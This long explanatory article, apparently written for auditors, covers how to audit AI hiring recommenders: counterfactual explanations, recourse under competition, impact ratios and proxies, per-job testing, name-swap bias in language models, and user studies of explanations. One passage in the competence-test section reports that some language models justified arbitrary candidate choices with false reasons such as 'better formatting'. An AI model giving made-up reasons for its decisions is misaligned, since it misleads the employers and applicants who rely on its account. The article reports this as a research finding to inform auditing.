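Varasteh and colleagues compare pairs directly, using films, music and Pinterest images. For each item in a user's history, their method estimates how much it supports the higher-ranked recommendation A and the lower-ranked B, and combines the two:

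weight = support for A × (1 − support for B)

An item that supports A at 0.9 and B at 0.8 gets a weight of 0.18, while one that supports A at 0.6 and B at 0.1 gets 0.54. Reasons that support both applicants therefore count for less, as bookkeeping should when comparing Ana and Ben. The program then deletes the items with the highest weights, a tenth of the history at a time, until B overtakes A.

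The best method in each test reversed 77% to 92% of the pairs by deleting an average of 7 to 24 items. That average excludes the pairs the method couldn't reverse, some of which may be impossible to reverse. Varasteh and colleagues doubt that any realistic change to a user's history would put *A Taste of Cherry*, an Iranian art film, above *Barbie*.

Many of the explanations also relied on popular items, which are the hubs of this kind of data. When the researchers excluded the most popular 15% from the explanations, the share of reversible pairs fell from 81% to 56% for films and from 87% to 24% for music with one recommender. An explanation such as "You would have seen a different film first if you hadn't liked *Titanic*" may be correct, but the user learns very little from it.

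In this set-up, two items compete for one user, so deleting something from the user's history can change both scores. In hiring, two applicants compete for one vacancy, so the equivalent is to delete something on the vacancy's side. For example, deleting the past hire lowers Ana's score to 0.55 and leaves Ben's unchanged.

### Effective explanations and short ones

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, tested eleven counterfactual explainers, which look for changes to the data that would alter a recommendation. They used six recommenders and data on fashion, films and music. In item-level tests, the explainer tries to push one recommended item out of the top three or five. In list-level tests, it looks for a single set of changes that pushes out the whole list.

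These are some item-level results for the top three, with a graph-based recommender:

| Explainer | Films: items pushed out | Films: links changed | Fashion: items pushed out | Fashion: links changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNR-Explainer | 19% | 1.2 | 58% | 1.9 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 37% | 4.6 | 45% | 1.1 |
| GREASE | 19% | 33 | 85% | 5.0 |
| CF² | 55% | 62,125 | 54% | 25 |
| C2Explainer | 98% | 222,185 | 61% | 157 |

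On the film data, C2Explainer nearly always succeeded, but no recruiter could read an explanation with 222,185 changes. The shortest explanations on that data failed about four times out of five. This trade-off between success and length isn't universal, since UNR-Explainer beat CF² with fewer than two changes on the much smaller fashion dataset. An auditor should ask for both the success rate and the number of changes, measured on a graph about as large as the employer's.

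Most explainers did about equally well at both levels, so a good item-level result is usually informative about the list level. CLEAR was an exception, pushing out 63% of the fashion items individually but only 37% in the list-level test. Neither test answers Ben's question, because the item-level test would show what could remove Ana from the shortlist but not who would replace her, and the list-level test would replace everybody.

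For recommenders that use only a person's own history, items near the bottom of the top five were easier to push out than those at the top, especially in the two larger datasets. Among the graph-based explainers, CLEAR and C2Explainer showed the same pattern, while results for GREASE, CF² and UNR-Explainer varied little with rank. A provider that demonstrates its explainer only on applicants just above the threshold may therefore be showing the easy cases. The auditor should also include applicants from the top of the ranking.

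### "With this certificate you would have been shortlisted"

A counterfactual about Ben assumes that nothing else changes. Nguyen and colleagues keep the model's parameters fixed throughout their tests, which is right for explaining a past decision. But Ben may read it as advice for his next application. By then, the provider may have retrained the model or the employer may have added a requirement.

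Whether a higher score gets an applicant shortlisted can depend on the other applicants. Suppose a payroll certificate would raise Ben's score from 0.55 to 0.72. With a fixed threshold of 0.70, he would make the shortlist regardless of how others scored. But many employers can interview only a set number of people. Suppose this one shortlists the ten highest scorers, and the tenth has 0.70. Ben and 19 other rejected applicants get the certificate, as the employer suggested, and reapply with scores of exactly 0.72. If four people score higher, those 20 compete for six places, and with ties broken at random, each has a 30% chance of being shortlisted.

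In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) analyses this problem, in which the cutoff rises even though the scoring model stays the same. Advice that anticipated the rise was considerably more likely to work than advice based on the old cutoff. Giving each person a separate target could make success more likely still, but would place a greater burden on applicants. Under some versions of the method, only selected people receive advice. An employer that adopted one would still owe the others an explanation wherever the law requires it.

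New applicants can raise the cutoff as well. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 rounds of people competing for limited places under nine sets of conditions. They counted how often those who followed the advice succeeded, and found that the advice was rarely reliable. Because the people were simulated, the results don't give a failure rate for real job seekers. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) tries to design advice that stays valid for a stated number of rounds, so that a candidate has time to act on it.

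If the employer shortlists a fixed number of applicants, "you would have been shortlisted" also means that someone else would not have been. In one of Golzadeh and colleagues' examples, adding two skills to Rayid Ghani's record puts him on a team of experts, and Marko Grobelnik loses his place.

Contrastive explanations also raise a privacy problem, because telling Ben exactly what separated him from Ana would reveal something about her. *PRINCE* (2019) avoids this by building explanations only from the user's own actions. Similarly, the employer could tell Ben which changes to his own record would have mattered, while the auditor examines both records in confidence. For example, the employer could write: "With a payroll certificate, your score on 3 June would have been 0.72 instead of 0.55. The threshold that day was 0.70. Both the score and the threshold may be different next time."

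## Measure outcomes by group and check that the criteria fit the job

Comparing Ana with Ben shows what separated two people, but an auditor has to count everyone who applied to find out whether the recommender disadvantages a group. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants belong to group A and 40 to group B, which could be two ethnic groups. The postcode path is less common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
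|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Have the bookkeeping and earlier-job paths | 60 | 40 |
| Also have the postcode path, and so reach 0.70 | 30 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

impact ratio = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.60

The screens for all 42 shortlisted applicants show the same two paths. A recruiter could check all 84 paths against the CVs and the vacancy and find every one true and relevant to the job. The groups still fare differently because of the path that the screens don't show.

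In the United States, regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a reason to look more closely. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb from guidance used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. The rule may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the agency's decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. Even without the rule, the ratio would remain a useful measure, and New York City's audits would still require it.

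Chance can also produce a gap, especially with only 100 applicants. The usual test divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect from luck:

z = difference in selection rates ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p* is the overall selection rate, 0.42, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. This gives a z of 1.99, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96, which chance alone would exceed about one time in 20. If one more person in group B had the postcode path, the ratio would be 0.65 and z would be 1.73. The shortlist would still fail the four-fifths rule but would no longer fail the statistical test. An auditor should therefore report the counts along with any verdict.

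### Proxies and past hires

Ana's recommender doesn't record which group an applicant belongs to, but postcodes carry that information because the two groups tend to live in different places. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, lists postcode, university and use of language as features that can stand in for race, gender or social background. He also describes the best-known case, an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own CVs. Amazon abandoned the tool, which had learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

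A link through a past hire is also a problem because it turns an earlier decision into a reason for the next one. All 42 people on the shortlist live in the past hire's postcode, so whoever gets the job will become another past hire from there. Nobody from Ben's postcode can reach the shortlist, so his neighbours will never have such a link unless the employer hires someone from his postcode without using the recommender.

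The original hire may have been fair. Perhaps the employer advertised in only one local newspaper that year, but the graph would still repeat the effect in every later round. Schellingerhout and colleagues warn more generally that recommenders trained only on historical data keep reinforcing past behaviour, including its biases and outdated habits.

### When a full list of paths can locate a proxy

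In a system that adds up path strengths, an auditor can calculate how much each path contributes to the gap between two groups' average scores:

contribution = strength × (share of group A with the path − share of group B with it)

| Path | Strength | Group A | Group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Earlier job | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
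| Same postcode as a past hire | 0.35 | 50% | 30% | 0.07 |
| Average score | | 0.725 | 0.655 | 0.07 |

The whole gap comes from the postcode path. To make this table, the auditor needs the full list of paths and each person's group. With only the displayed paths, their contributions would add up to 0 and the gap would remain unexplained.

With a graph neural network, the auditor would instead remove one type of path for every candidate and recalculate the scores. In the worked example, removing the postcode path brings both averages to 0.55.

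Even a complete list may not identify the proxy. A neural network could infer roughly where people live from their schools, former employers and local clubs, and each of those links might differ only slightly between the groups. Comparing many paths also produces false alarms. If an auditor compares 200 types of path, about 10 will differ at the usual 5% significance level by chance alone. Even a path that really is less common in one group is not necessarily improper, since the same could be true of a professional qualification.

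### Rural candidates and employers in OKRA

Schellingerhout and colleagues tested OKRA for differences between rural and urban areas of the Netherlands, with one measure for job seekers and another for companies:

- **Performance disparity** is the ranking quality (nDCG@10) for rural candidates minus that for urban candidates.
- **Disparate visibility** is the rural share of recommended vacancies minus the rural share of all vacancies, which was 65.8%.

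For both measures, 0 is ideal and a negative number means that the rural side does worse.

| Model | Performance disparity (candidates) | Disparate visibility (employers) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | −0.001 | −0.102 |
| Doc2Vec | −0.086 | −0.062 |
| Multilingual e5 | −0.067 | −0.047 |
| conSultantBERT | +0.017 | −0.035 |
| GraphTransformer | −0.046 | −0.071 |
| OKRA without its middle layers | −0.042 | −0.070 |
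| OKRA | −0.066 | −0.060 |

OKRA ranked jobs less well for rural candidates than for others, scoring 0.066 lower on a measure where it scored 0.77 overall. Rural employers had 65.8% of the vacancies but only about 59.8% of the recommendations. Every model under-represented rural employers, and word matching did so the most, even though it treated rural and non-rural candidates almost identically. A provider that reported only one of these measures could therefore give a very misleading impression.

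The results did not support Schellingerhout and colleagues' expectation that the most accurate models would be the least fair. The results cover one company's data, because the public dataset lacked detailed locations. The researchers report no margins of error, so differences of one or two hundredths between models may mean little.

Neither measure is an impact ratio. Performance disparity compares rankings with past outcomes, so a recommender could reproduce those outcomes equally well for both groups even if employers had treated one group badly. Disparate visibility is easier to apply to a shortlist. Group B makes up 40% of the applicants for Ana's job but 28.6% of the shortlist (12 of 42 people), so its disparate visibility is −0.114.

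### A good average can hide bad results for particular jobs

The auditor also has to decide which applications to count together. Suppose Ana's prospective employer also uses the recommender for a warehouse job, with 40 applicants from group A and 60 from group B. It shortlists 12 from group A and 30 from group B, so the rates are again 30% and 50%, but this time group B has the higher rate. Across the two jobs, 42 of 100 applicants from each group make a shortlist. The combined impact ratio is 1.00, although the ratio for each job is 0.60.

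*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reported in June on a Stanford study that found this kind of masking in practice. The study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 received a recommendation.

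An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had pooled all the applications and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio among these groups was 0.90. They then tested each position separately:

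1. Keep the positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race.
2. Divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.
3. Count a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.80 and z is at least 1.96.
4. Tighten the statistical test to allow for the hundreds of positions, so that no more than about 5% of the findings should be false alarms.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
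|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact, before step 4 | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Positions with adverse impact, after step 4 | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Dunham gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

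The games did not overtly contain demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish what caused the gaps. The training data is a plausible cause, because a model built to find people who resemble the current staff can carry forward earlier hiring decisions, much as a past-hire link does.

About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. The researchers expect they undercounted the problem, since many positions had too few usable applications to test. They also caution that CV screening may behave differently from games, but their advice to measure each position separately should apply to any tool. They point out that the official example for New York City's audits appears to merge data across positions and even employers.

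Testing each job separately leaves the auditor with smaller samples. With half as many applicants for Ana's job and the same selection rates, z would be only 1.40. The auditor could combine several hiring rounds for the same job, which adds data without mixing payroll applicants with warehouse applicants.

Testing jobs one by one can also miss people whom the same provider's models reject everywhere. In the pymetrics data, 4% of those who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than independent decisions would produce. A simulation suggested that people would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A graph shared by many employers could have a similar effect if the same missing skill or misread job title affected each of an applicant's applications.

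### Bias that changes direction between model generations

An auditor can't assume which group a language model will favour when it screens candidates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or a typically White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview for a real entry-level job.

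The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

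Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models to behave explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one older model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. When forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models generally picked White men least often, although GPT-5 chose almost evenly.

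Real CVs can produce quite different results. For *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues removed names and contact details from about 10,000 applications and had nine language models score them. Each model's lowest impact ratio by race was between 0.64 and 0.81, and only one model's was above 0.80. GPT-4o gave above-median scores most often to Asian applicants and least often to Native American applicants.

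These results are consistent with the experiments with names, because swapping names keeps everything else in the CV constant and so detects only a reaction to the name. Group selection rates also reflect schools, employers, wording and any real differences in qualifications. In the worked example, changing an applicant's name wouldn't change any score, so the impact ratio would still be 0.60. An auditor needs both tests and should repeat them whenever the provider switches to a new model, because the new model's bias may differ in direction as well as size.

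### Auditing one decision at a time

An impact ratio of 0.60 doesn't identify which of the 58 rejected applicants the postcode affected. In August 2026, Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposed a method for finding such people. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their known proxies, sets them to the values of the favoured group, and scores the applicant again:

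shift = actual score − score with the listed features changed

A negative shift means the listed features lowered the score. If the change also moves the applicant across the threshold, the method flags the decision for a person to review, starting with the largest shifts. It needs only two scores per applicant and no access to the model's code.

Barach tested it on two public datasets, one of census records and one of criminal defendants, using scoring models he had trained. In the census data, an income above $50,000 stood in for passing the screening. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the people who had lost a favourable decision because of the protected features, compared with 6% when people were reviewed simply because they belonged to a disadvantaged group. The advantage shrank as more decisions were reviewed, and finding 80% of those affected meant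 reviewing 34% of all decisions.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The test counts a decision as biased if it changes when the auditor alters the listed features, and the method ranks decisions by the size of that same change, so it was likely to do well. The experiment does show that a person's group is a poor guide to whether the model treated that person differently.

The results also depend on what the auditor lists. If the auditor lists only sex and ethnicity, every shift in the worked example is 0, because the recommender uses neither. If the auditor adds the postcode path, all 58 rejected applicants have a shift of −0.35 and are flagged. They are 30 people from group A (half the group) and 28 from group B (70%). Ben is flagged whichever group he belongs to. The auditor can use the shifts to identify whom the postcode rule excluded, and the group rates to see that it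 excluded a larger share of group B.

Reversing the flagged decisions did not equalize outcomes between groups in Barach's data either. In the census test, the impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45 for sex and from 0.39 to 0.58 for race. The features he treated as merit, such as education and working hours, also carried information about sex and race.

The explanations can be incomplete too. One applicant would have scored 66.3 instead of 28.1 without the protected features, a difference of about 38 points. The three listed reasons added up to only 21.5 points, probably because the breakdown comes from a simplified, linear copy of the scoring model. Barach presents the method as a way to choose cases for human review and does not recommend automatic correction.

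### Equal rates and sound criteria are different things

If the third path in Ana's recommender led through a payroll certificate instead of a postcode, and the same 42 people had it, the selection rates would still be 50% and 30%, with a ratio of 0.60. But the employer might be able to defend using the certificate by showing that people who hold it make fewer payroll errors, a defense it could hardly make for the postcode. Bommasani and colleagues note that under US law an adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but does not by itself make a practice illegal. It also matters whether a less discriminatory procedure would meet the same business need.

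Validity is the degree to which a score measures or predicts the ability to do the job. Equal selection rates don't guarantee validity. If the employer lowered the threshold to 0.50, all 100 applicants would make the shortlist and the impact ratio would be 1.00, but the recommender wouldn't have narrowed the pool.

Webster calls a more subtle version of this the "Illusion of Neutrality": a tool looks fair because it can barely distinguish one candidate from another. He tested the free versions of eight AI services in 2025, giving each one CVs that matched the job and CVs written for quite different jobs. These are the scores out of 100 that two of them gave for a post as a human resources (HR) manager:

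| CV | ChatGPT (fast version) | Grok (fast version) |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-centre team manager in banking | 61 | 92 |
| Senior finance manager | 24 | 89 |

When Webster changed only the names on the HR and finance CVs, Grok's average scores stayed the same for every group. That result would have counted in Grok's favour in an ordinary bias audit.

He then applied for a finance director's job with two CVs from someone who had only worked in the service industry. One used financial terms absurdly, for example by mentioning overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave this CV 92 and the plain one 15. Le Chat's slower version gave the first 89.5 and the second 10, while the fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both low scores. Newer versions have replaced these models, and none of them was a dedicated hiring product, but the test is easy to repeat. A graph-based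 system could fail it if its parser turned "overheard colleagues discussing bookkeeping" into "has skill bookkeeping". The auditor can submit such a CV and check whether a path through that skill appears.

### What the competence tests measure

Castleman and colleagues tested finer distinctions. They started from 186 job advertisements and proceeded as follows:

1. Separate the required qualifications in the advertisement from the preferred ones.
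2. Have a language model write a CV that meets exactly the required ones.
3. Make a weaker copy by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger copy by adding preferred ones.
4. Ask the model under test to pick the better candidate, or to decline if the two are equal.
5. Repeat with reworded CVs that have the same qualifications but suggest a different race or gender. Here the right answer is to decline.

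The ranges below reflect two sets of CVs, written by different language models. The last column covers software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better CV, one qualification apart | Picked the better CV, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
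| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The stronger models were good at this, and their successors are probably better. Most mistakes on unequal pairs were refusals to choose, not choices of the weaker candidate. Llama's 96% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because Llama also declined to choose between many candidates who were clearly different. Some models justified arbitrary choices with false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. On real CVs from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average.

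This test counts a qualification as relevant if the advertisement lists it, so a model that perfectly followed an unnecessary degree requirement would get full marks. The results therefore show how well a model applies the employer's stated criteria, but not whether those criteria identify good employees.

A provider's accuracy figure can also leave out job performance. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring platform Eightfold, compared the language models with the company's own Match Score. Match Score did better on fairness, with a lowest impact ratio by race of 0.957, and on accuracy, with 0.85 against 0.77 for the best language model. The accuracy figure is the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than an unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5. "Successful" means that the person reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or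 a hire, so the comparison does not measure how well anyone did the job. Match Score was trained on other hiring data, which gave it an advantage in predicting employers' decisions.

### Why a named skill may not matter for the job

The path on Ana's screen includes the link "vacancy requires bookkeeping", which records a requirement in the job advertisement. The path would look the same whether the employer had thought carefully about that requirement or had copied it from an advertisement written before the company bought software that does the bookkeeping.

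A high path strength doesn't show that the job requires bookkeeping either. In a model trained on past decisions, it may mean only that recruiters liked to see bookkeeping on a CV. The employer can't check by comparing current applicants with and without the skill, because all 100 have it. The same is true of existing staff if the employer has always insisted on bookkeeping.

To find out whether the skill matters, the employer needs a measure on which people differ. It could give applicants a short bookkeeping exercise, hire without using the scores, and later compare the scores with the number of payroll errors each person makes. A small employer would need years to collect enough cases, so it may have to rely instead on a careful description of the work by people who do it. The employer also needs to choose its measure of success carefully. Webster warns that length of employment, for example,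 may reflect past conditions at a workplace more than ability.

For each path that affects the score, an auditor can ask the employer four questions:

1. Which task in this job requires the skill or experience?
2. Who decided that, and when did they last check?
3. What evidence is there that people with more of it do the job better?
4. Would another criterion work as well and exclude fewer people from one group?

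The employer could probably answer the first question sensibly for bookkeeping and the earlier payroll job, but it would have no answer for the postcode. Without the postcode path, all 100 applicants tie at 0.55, so nothing job-related in the recommender's scoring separates the 42 people it shortlisted from the rest. The employer would have to choose on some other job-related basis, perhaps the bookkeeping exercise or how much payroll work each person has done.

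## Test whether recruiters decide better with the path in view

A path can be true, faithful and relevant to the job and still not help the employer, because recruiters may misread it or ignore it. Researchers study this by asking people whether they find an explanation helpful, quizzing them on what it means, or counting how often they make the right choice when they can see it.

The results can differ for the same person. A recruiter might like Ana's two paths because they are short and sensible, wrongly believe that the paths put her ahead of Ben, and still pick the right person for the interview. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people's ratings did not predict how well they did on decision tasks. It also mentions the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works. A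 provider's satisfaction survey is therefore weak evidence that its explanations improve hiring.

### What people like to see

In the six interviews from 2023, applicants preferred short texts, recruiters preferred fuller ones, and hiring managers preferred graphs. The two recruiters disagreed about length, though, because a short text makes it quicker to compare candidates. Both recruiters could read the graph, but one said "it means little to me".

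Schellingerhout and colleagues hand-picked examples that looked sensible, so the participants' answers concern the format of the model's explanations more than their quality. Some participants could point to the most important part of an explanation but couldn't connect the parts into a whole. The researchers therefore added a question to their interview guide asking people to put the explanation in their own words. An employer could ask its recruiters the same question.

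Recruiters said they would always want to check a recommendation against the CV and the vacancy. One company representative was more trusting and would use the simplified graph as a sanity check if the model performed well enough. This person would then trust the model as long as the explanation seemed reasonable, a check Ana's screen would easily pass.

Applicants may judge a decision differently from the people who make it. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment by Piercy and Baumler in which nearly 250 people applied online for a role they wanted and were then accepted or rejected. How fair they found the decision didn't seem to depend on whether they were told it was made by an algorithm, a manager or a manager using an algorithm. The result doesn't show whether Ben would have found his rejection fairer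 if he had been given a reason, because knowing who decided doesn't tell him why he was rejected.

### Thirty people, with real and shuffled weights

The closest published test of path explanations in hiring comes from Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, in *Creating Healthy Friction* (2024). Ten job seekers, ten recruiters and ten company representatives took part, all in the Netherlands or Dutch-speaking. Each did the following:

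1. Read a CV or a vacancy and a list of five possible matches, in random order.
2. Look at the explanations, which came as a text, a bar chart and a graph. By default these covered the three paths with the highest attention weights in a graph neural network.
3. Choose the best match while thinking aloud.
4. Rate the explanations and answer questions about them.
5. Do it all again with the same five matches and the other kind of explanation.

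In one round, the explanations used the model's real attention weights. In the other, the researchers randomised the weights, so the same facts appeared with arbitrary importance. One purpose of such a control is to measure how much people like an explanation that doesn't reflect the model at all.

| Average for all 30 people | Random weights | Real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0–3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
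| Time to decide | 366 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Transparency (1–10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1–10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust (1–10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

People rated the real explanations slightly higher than random ones but made slightly worse choices with them. Both patterns appeared in all three groups. For example, recruiters' correctness was 1.40 with real weights and 1.80 with random ones. The researchers tested each group separately and found no significant difference on any measure. They did not test the combined averages.

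Only 7 of the 30 people changed their choice between rounds, so the whole gap in correctness, nine points in total, comes from them. One choice can be worth up to three points, so three people choosing differently could have closed the gap. This result does not show that real explanations make recruiters worse.

The think-aloud comments are more informative. Recruiters and company representatives most often chose a candidate whose work experience resembled the vacancy. With the real weights, this experience was also the model's most important feature. With the random weights it was less important than average, but participants still described it as the model's main argument because they had already decided that it mattered.

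Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, observed something similar when they showed people how heavily a model weighs each piece of information. People changed their own weighting to match, but they adjusted their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. This could have a lasting effect in hiring. A recruiter who sees "bookkeeping" beside every high score may start to value it more, even though it doesn't distinguish any of the 100 applicants from the others.

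A display that strongly emphasises one path can also push people towards a mistake. The real weights often gave one path more than 0.9, and one participant picked the wrong candidate because the graph showed a much thicker line for that person. The random weights were nearly equal, so no path stood out and people relied on their own knowledge.

### What the Maastricht result can support

Thirty people are plenty for interviews, but each statistical test compared ten results with ten others. The test was also designed for separate groups, although the same people did both rounds. With so few results and an unpaired test, only a very large effect could have shown up. A paired test would have made better use of the data.

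Repeating the list made an effect even harder to find, because most people made up their minds in the first round and only confirmed their choice in the second. The second round was usually faster regardless of the type of explanation. Schellingerhout and colleagues also compared decision times using only the first rounds and again found no significant difference, but they had just ten people per comparison.

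The two kinds of explanation were also very similar. Randomising the weights changed the thickness of lines and the length of bars, but in the text, which most people preferred, it often changed only a phrase such as "somewhat important" to "very important". Everyone had some explanation when choosing, so the study tested whether correct weights help, but it can't show whether seeing the paths is better than seeing none.

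The task was only partly realistic. ChatGPT had written the CVs from lists of skills and past jobs, and participants made choices on behalf of invented people and companies. Some of the job seekers found it hard to choose for someone else, especially when they knew little about the field.

"Correct" was also defined narrowly. The data came from Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment platform that records whether a job seeker and an employer had no contact, looked at each other's details, were put in touch or were matched. The correct answer was the option that had got furthest through these stages. A recruiter who chose someone better at the job could score 0 if the platform had recorded no contact. The recommender ranked the options only moderately well (nDCG 0.606), so a faithful explanation would sometimes have supported the wrong person.

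Despite these limits, the study is a good reason to distrust high ratings. A provider could truthfully advertise that users rated its explanations 7.43 out of 10 for transparency, even though explanations with random weights scored 7.12.

Participants also disliked paths that ran through other candidates, such as one showing that a person with similar skills had once filled the vacancy. They found this argument weak or even nonsensical, and it reduced their trust. Some suggested referring to "similar candidates" in general instead. Ana's postcode path also runs through another candidate. A recruiter who saw it in full would probably object, but "similar candidates have filled this post" would hide that the similarity was based on address.

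Participants preferred to compare the matches themselves, although the researchers had expected them to want an explanation of why one match ranked above another. Some participants already felt overwhelmed. An auditor still needs the comparison of Ana and Ben, but adding it to every recruiter's screen could do more harm than good.

### Higher ratings, but no general gain in understanding

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, a much larger study, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) measured understanding directly. They showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard modelled on a commercial recruiting tool, which ranked applicants and gave them grades and skill-match figures. The top applicant had an A grade despite a much lower skill match than the applicants below, with no explanation on the screen.

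After this plain version, each manager saw a second one with one of three additions:

- **Important features** marked the information that had influenced the result.
- **"What if?"** described changes that would have led to a different result.
- **Ranking criteria** described what the model generally looks for.

The managers rated each version for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. They also judged five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", by answering yes, no or "you can't tell". "You can't tell" was correct when the screen didn't show enough information to decide. Someone guessing at random would get about 1.7 out of 5.

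All three additions raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The gains were statistically significant only among managers with medium or high AI literacy, which Kalff and Simbeck measured by asking people to rate their own knowledge. The quiz results were much less encouraging. Each cell shows the average number of correct answers before and after the addition, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

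| Addition | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

People in every group were worse at reading the screen when it included the ranking criteria, although on average they rated it more highly. The extra text may have led them to answer yes or no when they should have said they couldn't tell. Ana's screen could lead recruiters to make the same mistake. If they are asked whether it shows everything that raised her score, they should answer "you can't tell", but its two tidy reasons may tempt them to say yes.

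The large gain from important features needs some caution because that high-literacy group started unusually low. The other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard. Measured from their average, the gain would be about 1 point instead of 1.37. Marking the relevant features probably did help these managers, since a 1-point gain is still substantial and 3.35 is the best result in the table.

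Everyone saw the plain version first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second set of answers. The order can't easily explain why one addition helped and another hurt, since it was the same for all the groups. The self-ratings are a bigger problem, because managers who considered themselves highly AI-literate did worse than the others on the plain dashboard, which suggests that some were overconfident. An employer that wants to know who can read the display should test people rather than rely on their self-ratings.

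The "what if?" result also matters for Ben's explanation, which tells him how a certificate would have changed his score. Kalff and Simbeck tested managers using a dashboard, and applicants may find one concrete sentence in a letter easier to follow. But the employer should test the explanation with a few applicants before assuming they will understand it.

A smaller set of findings supports the same conclusion. In *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI*, Hannibal, Bauer and colleagues (2025) showed people a job match containing something likely to damage their trust, and varied how a mock recommender called JobMatcher explained the match. The explanations had limited effect on people's trust in the algorithm or their understanding of the match.

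### How closely people follow biased recommendations

None of these studies measured what happens when the recommendations are biased. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, did so with 528 people in the United States, who made 1,526 usable selections for 16 occupations. The procedure for each selection was:

1. The participant reads a job description and five CVs. Two belong to equally qualified White men, two to equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and one to somebody clearly unqualified.
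2. The screen may also show which candidates a simulated AI recommends.
3. The participant has four minutes to choose three people for an interview.

Anyone who avoids the unqualified candidate must choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often the majority was White. The moderate bias in the table copies the preferences they had measured in three language models or reverses them, and the extreme bias always favours one side. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

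| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

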